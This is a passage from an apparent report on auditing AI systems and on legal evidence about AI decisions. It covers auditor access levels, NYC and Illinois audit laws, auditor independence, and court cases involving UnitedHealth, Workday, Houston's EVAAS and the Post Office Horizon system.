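### Documents, queries and access to the model

What an auditor can establish about the models depends heavily on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish three kinds in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With *black-box* access, auditors can only send requests and read the answers. *White-box* access covers the weights and internal calculations, and *outside-the-box* access covers information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The table applies these categories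 to the language model.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the supplier says it built, tested and approved | Whether the documents are accurate |
| Queries | How the service answers the requests the auditor thought of | Rare faults, and whether customers get the same service as the auditor |
| Weights | Where the model is easiest to mislead, and which internal signals affect its answers | Which instructions and settings the supplier used in January |
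| Internal records | What the developers knew, changed and left out of their public documents | Anything that nobody recorded |

Auditors can prove faults with queries more easily than they can rule them out. An auditor who sends a system 400 sets of bank statements and finds a summary that omits a reversed payment has proved a fault. Even if all 400 summaries are correct, the system might still omit a reversed payment when a page has an unusual layout.

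An auditor who has the weights can search more efficiently by calculating which small changes to the statements would most increase the chance of an omission. Casper and colleagues also point out that auditors can train the model a little further, which may bring out abilities or faults that ordinary requests don't reveal.

For the designer's complaint, though, the internal records would probably be more useful than the weights. They could show that the supplier had added a hidden instruction in January to keep financial summaries short, which auditors could not learn from the weights. The best evidence comes from using both, for example by running new tests on the old model with the old instruction.

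### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to restrict access to weights, because someone who stole them could run the model without paying to train it and could remove its safeguards. Training methods are also valuable to competitors, who may later hire the same auditing firm.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor could run white-box tests through a special interface on the developer's servers without downloading the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises. A contract could penalize leaks. Schnabl and colleagues built an enclave that goes further by letting an auditor test a model without seeing its weights.

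These compromises solve much of the security problem, but the developer still controls the test environment. An auditor who works through the developer's interface needs a way to confirm which model is behind it, such as a signed report from the hardware. Limits on copying can also make it harder to meet ISAE 3000, which requires working papers from which an experienced outsider could understand what the auditor did and found. If the developer keeps the notes, a second auditor may be unable to check the first one's work.

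### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City was the first place to require commercial users of AI in hiring to pay for independent audits. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, Local Law 144 bars employers from using such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department has enforced the law since July 2023.

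The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Its main result is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply with that law, though other laws against discrimination apply.

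For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for employers' audit reports and notices as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer. The students checked 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software when only one needs an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When the researchers asked employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply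 to them.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but the published results may look better than the full set would. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had removed a report with two ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students started. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but employers had a motive, since a low ratio could help someone sue them. The published audits therefore have the same weakness as a sample from an incomplete log.

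Most employers rent their hiring tools, and Wright and colleagues report that neither the employer nor its auditor typically gets direct access to the vendor's training data and internal systems. Auditors could also leave out groups that made up less than 2 percent of the data, and these exclusions removed a fifth of the impact ratios.

Later research found more audits but no sign that publishing them had become normal. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all 44 reports they could find by early November 2024. The reports covered 116 audits, and only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one.

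In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

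The department relied mainly on complaints, although job seekers rarely know that a tool has assessed them. And when the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and didn't check whether the hotline was failing to pass them on.

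The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to fix the handling of complaints and, where appropriate, to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a more aggressive department with more money, more staff and a new research division, and listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

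Stricter enforcement will probably lead to more published audits, but won't improve them much if auditors still have to choose their own methods. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules specify much of what an audit must report but leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore both follow the rules, examine the same tool and reach different results.

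According to Cunningham and Witt, a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from New York's framework but requires only notices and disclosure. If someone sues, courts there may still consider the company's tests for bias.

### Audits of AI developers in Illinois

SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. Cooley (2026) sees the law as a possible shift in AI regulation from disclosure to outside verification.

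The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, describes material deviations and assesses internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.

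The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The strictest of these restrictions may make it hard for auditors to produce proper working papers, although the Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards".

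The criteria are a bigger weakness. Each developer writes its own safety framework, which must cover ten subjects, such as how it defines dangerous capabilities and protects its weights, but the Act doesn't set the thresholds. A developer with vague promises could therefore get a clean report more easily than one with strict, specific ones. Accountants have had detailed common standards for decades, but there are no comparable, generally accepted standards for the safety of frontier models.

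The audits will also be of little use to the designer's bank. The frameworks concern catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Passing an audit in 2028 won't show whether the supplier's language model summarises bank statements correctly.

### When the public sees a redacted report

An Illinois developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general can also request the report, but that copy is redacted too.

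For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than leaving evidence out without saying so. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't examine that evidence to see whether they agree with METR's interpretation, so they have to rely on its judgement.

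METR's reviewers disagreed with Anthropic on at least one point. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with access can therefore add something even to a heavily redacted report, because the public learns of the disagreement, though it can't fully judge who is right.

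### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The bank chooses the accounting firm and pays its fee. Both know that the firm may lose next year's work if it gives an adverse opinion. Professional ethics rules require auditors to be independent, and the Illinois General Assembly added that a developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other and that the fee may not depend on the result. Neither rule stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

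There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Duflo and colleagues (2013), cited by Wright and colleagues, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

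The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that payment alone caused the problem. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of an underwriter's review. Still, a supervisor could use the same approach by choosing the firm, billing the bank and having a second firm retest a few of the 59 refusals. British financial regulators can already appoint an outside expert to review a bank at the bank's expense.

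## Evidence in complaints and lawsuits

Audits may help the bank's supervisor, but the designer wants the loan, or compensation for losing it. If the bank rejects the complaint, the designer can go to a regulator or sue. The result depends heavily on who has to prove what, because the bank has most of the evidence on its computers.

### From complaint to court

At the complaint stage, nobody has a formal burden of proof. The bank has to give its reasons, and in the EU the designer can also demand a copy of the personal data the bank holds, which should include the half-page summary.

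In the EU, the designer can then complain to the data protection authority, which can order the bank to hand over information. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the bank must be able to show that it followed the rules, including the rule that personal data must be accurate. It can't do this if it has lost the inputs to the score.

A claim for damages is harder. The designer must prove a breach of the GDPR and a loss that it caused. The mistaken returned payment is good evidence of a breach, but the corrected score of 588 was still below the cut-off, so an underwriter would have decided the application anyway and might have refused it. To show that the underwriter would have approved it, the designer would need figures on how often underwriters approve applicants who score about 588, and only the bank has them.

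Under EU equality law, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU Court of Justice held that if women showed they earned less on average under a pay system nobody outside management could follow, the employer had to prove that the system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the file on the person hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against it in court. A bank with an opaque scoring model could face both arguments if it approved men more often than women.

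An American court would normally require the designer to show that a claim, such as that the bank's notice left out a principal reason, is more likely true than not. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which is called *discovery*. But the documents may no longer exist. The designer has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, while the bank has to keep the records of a personal loan for only 25 months, unless it learns of an official investigation or a lawsuit. After a refusal in January 2027, the designer could sue until January 2032, but the bank could delete the score and the summary in February 2029.

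### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

Two current American cases show what discovery can and can't obtain. In the first, patients and their families are suing the health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used it in place of doctors to refuse payment. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The remaining claims are mainly for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth stated in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide.

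On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota settled a dispute over seven categories of evidence in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The party requesting documents must first show that they are relevant. The party refusing must then show that they are irrelevant or that producing them would be an undue burden. The table gives the main results.

| UnitedHealth had to produce | UnitedHealth could withhold |
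|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Papers on nH Predict from the company's AI Review Board, and the members' names | Documents about facilities where it doesn't use nH Predict |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of staff who recommend care, back to November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other employees |
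| Projected savings on this kind of care from buying naviHealth, the company that runs nH Predict | The group's overall revenue and profits |

The plaintiffs don't need the source code because their claim is about who made the decisions, not whether the program calculated correctly. The evidence the designer could get would also depend on the claim. If the designer claimed that the underwriter never reviewed the application, the designer could ask for screen logs and staff targets, but would have a weaker case for seeing the scoring model. The model would be relevant if the claim were that the bank's notice gave the wrong reasons.

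The court also ordered documents from 2017 onwards, although UnitedHealth started using nH Predict in July 2019. Changes in training, incentives and refusals around that date could be circumstantial evidence of what the program did. A company that keeps records only from the day it installs an AI system could not compare the periods before and after, even if doing so would help its case.

Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* that UnitedHealth needed an extra month to produce tens of thousands of documents. At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. The central question of whether the program replaced doctors was still open.

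### Bias tests that Workday could keep private

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through software from Workday, and every employer rejected him. He and others allege that Workday's AI screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, disabled or over forty. They asked for the results of the company's tests for bias, along with the code and data behind them.

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over the tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that privilege covers communications with a lawyer, not facts. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black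 Box Stays Partially Closed*, a law firm's account of the case, the judge distinguished raw data from the lawyers' choices about what to compile and compare, which can reveal their legal thinking. A district judge upheld the decision in June.

Workday did not lose the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it uses favourable results to defend itself in court. This limit is reasonable, because otherwise a company could show the court its good results and hide the bad ones.

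The plaintiffs also wanted data on people who had applied to Workday's customers. Workday's contract gives the customers ownership of that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so Beeler found that Workday didn't control it and couldn't be forced to produce it. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The designer could get stuck in the same way if the bank and its supplier each referred requests for the hidden instructions to the other.

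Workday had to produce federal reports on the make-up of its workforce, because it uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the company must also face claims under California law. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

### Scores that Houston's teachers couldn't check

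Houston's school district bought EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that rated teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved. According to Courthouse News, the district announced a goal of dismissing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Seven teachers and their union sued. Midpage notes that teachers received summary reports and lists of the pupils linked to them, but not the algorithms or the full data used for comparison. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets and didn't share them with the district either.

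Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, let the teachers go to trial on procedural due process but rejected their other claims. Procedural due process is the constitutional right to a fair procedure before a public body takes away something like a job. Without the missing information, teachers couldn't find out whether their scores contained a mistake. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but said it wouldn't correct just one teacher's score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

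Smith didn't think the teachers were entitled to SAS's secrets, but held that if a secret algorithm made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to stop using it for dismissals. Under the EU court's approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judge or regulator instead sees the secret material and decides how much to disclose.

The case settled before trial. According to a union press release reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to the AFT, the national teachers' union.

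The designer couldn't use this constitutional argument against a private bank, but the settlement contains a good practical test. The bank could pass it for the scoring model by letting an outside expert re-run the application. For the hosted language model, the bank would need the supplier's help.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon showed money missing from their branches, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions, usually for theft or false accounting.

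A rule of evidence made these cases harder to defend. Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. *The use of computer evidence in court* (Harris, 2025) explains that this requirement was then replaced by a presumption that a computer worked unless there is evidence that it didn't. The presumption saves time in ordinary cases, because routine records such as till receipts don't need an expert witness.

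It is much less fair when only one side can look for faults. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely, although the Post Office long denied that they could. Fujitsu also held detailed transaction data that prosecutors often didn't obtain or disclose. A branch manager therefore had to produce evidence of a fault without access to the records that would have revealed one.

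In 2019 the High Court found in a civil case that Horizon contained errors that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and criticised the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024. A tamper-evident log alone wouldn't have prevented the wrongful convictions, because it would have preserved false shortfalls as reliably as true ones.

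The presumption appears to remain in force despite the scandal. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on whether to change it, and the ministry's page still lists this as a closed call for evidence. The review covers only criminal cases, so it wouldn't change the rules for a civil claim about a loan.

Simply restoring the old rule might lead to routine certificates that nobody checks. Requiring prosecutors to disclose known faults and audit reports before relying on the presumption would probably help more, because defendants would have something specific to investigate.

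### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further for people harmed by defective products. Directive 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. It could apply, for example, if a hospital's AI system calculated the wrong dose of a drug and injured a patient.

Under Article 9, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the order can include new documents that the manufacturer compiles from existing evidence. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a large volume of raw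 logs may not be enough.

Article 10 starts from the usual rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the damage.

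The second presumption could make logging more valuable. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks the legally required means of recording its operation. But for AI in medical devices, the AI Act's logging duty doesn't start until August 2028, so a patient couldn't rely on a breach of that duty before then.

Even after disclosure, the evidence may be so complex that the patient would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link. In that case, the court must presume either one if the patient shows that it is likely. The recitals give the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with tests showing that the software calculated the dose correctly.

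These rules don't help the designer, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't by themselves create liability. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have introduced disclosure and presumptions for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The designer therefore still depends on the GDPR, equality law and national law.

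### Getting a record into court and getting people to believe it

A judge first decides whether evidence is *admissible*, meaning that the court may consider it. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how much to believe it, which is called its *weight*. A signed log affects these two decisions in different ways.

| Issue | What a signed log adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
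| Admissibility: is this the bank's original record? | A qualified person can certify that a copy's hash matches the original's | Whether the entries are true |
| Admissibility: is the score reliable enough to use as an opinion on risk? | The log identifies the model version, so both sides can look up its test results | Whether the model predicts default accurately |
| Weight: did the bank rewrite the record after the complaint? | An outside witness's hash from 12 January is strong evidence that it didn't | Whether the bank logged everything in January |

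American federal courts have accepted certificates of this kind in place of a live witness since 2017, under Federal Rule of Evidence 902. Even without a certificate, the bank needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the bank says it is, and an unsigned log with a knowledgeable witness would usually meet that standard. The signature therefore affects how much weight the record carries more than whether the court admits it.

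What the bank has to show about the score also depends on why it offers the score as evidence. If the bank offers the score of 571 only to show what the underwriter saw, the score doesn't have to be accurate. But if the bank offers it to prove that the designer was likely to default, the bank is using the model much like an expert witness, and a certificate that the score is authentic shouldn't be enough.

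### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American courts already test the reliability of an AI tool when an expert relies on it. The law is less clear when a witness merely "pressed the button", as Furman (2026) puts it in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards for experts to AI output offered without an expert. The side offering the output would have to show that it helps the court, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

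The advisory committee published a first version of its proposal in August 2025. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" evidence was too broad a category. Others disagreed about whether a party should ever be able to use AI output without an expert. NACA (2026), an association of consumer advocates, pointed out that the proposal would let a party introduce AI output without an expert in the subject.

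The committee's revised draft of May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under its explanatory note, courts should look at which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached a result, courts should usually reject the result, unless an expert shows how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low.

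This seems a sensible approach to opaque models, because a court can learn a lot from a good test even if nobody can interpret the model. Another question in the note is whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, who in the designer's case are freelancers.

Rule 707 isn't law and may never be. In May the committee decided against a new round of public comment and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

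Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, proposes treating AI output as hearsay instead. American courts generally don't let witnesses repeat what someone else told them to prove that it was true, but they allow many exceptions. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives his argument that these rules could also sort reliable AI statements from unreliable ones. Furman's committee considers hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal would still stop a police officer from casually testifying that a chatbot had identified the culprit.

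### When better records backfire

Better records don't always make organisations more accountable, because they can discourage candour. For example, the designer's lawyer could use the committee's own test results in court to show that the bank knew its summaries sometimes counted payments returned by mistake. A bank whose committee discussed the fault but wrote nothing down might be in a stronger position.

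The Workday ruling gives companies a more respectable way to limit what they reveal. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend running bias tests under the direction of lawyers. A company that follows this advice may still test its tools and fix them. But Workday shared its results only with people who needed them for legal advice. If other companies do the same, the engineers who maintain a tool may not see any evidence that it is unfair.

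Detailed records can also shift blame to the last person involved. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Video and streaming records showed that the safety driver had been looking away from the road, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture and oversight of drivers.

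The designer's underwriter is in a similar position. The log contains a name, a click and three minutes in the file, but has no entry for the manager who expected twenty decisions an hour. Collecting evidence about managers as well would fill this gap. The UnitedHealth order includes staff incentives and the AI Review Board's papers, and lawsuits such as the PxDx case use doctors' workload figures.

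### Penalties for missing records

The usual reply to the problem of candour is that destroying evidence should leave a party worse off than keeping it. In American federal courts, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If records are lost because it failed to do so, and they can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable (an *adverse inference*) or decide the case against that party.

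This deters people from deleting a summary after a complaint, but does less to prevent careless record-keeping. If the bank's software deleted the summary automatically in February, before the designer complained in March, the bank probably had no duty yet to preserve it for a lawsuit. Deleting it so early would still have broken Regulation B, but that doesn't automatically entitle the designer to an adverse inference. If the committee never wrote down its concerns, the bank had no record of them to preserve.

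Rules on the burden of proof work better when an organisation produces no evidence. An organisation that can't demonstrate compliance has a problem under the GDPR's accountability rule, even if it never created the relevant record. *Danfoss* has a similar effect on an employer that can't explain its pay system. Such an organisation gains little by keeping poor records, because it needs good ones to defend itself.

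Legislators can also reward candour directly. Regulation B already lets lenders keep the results of some voluntary tests of their compliance with credit discrimination rules privileged, provided they take appropriate corrective action when a test shows a likely violation. The test must produce new information, for example by sending people to pose as applicants, so a study of existing loan files wouldn't qualify. Applicants lose access to the test results but not to their loan files, and lenders have a reason to look for discrimination and correct it.
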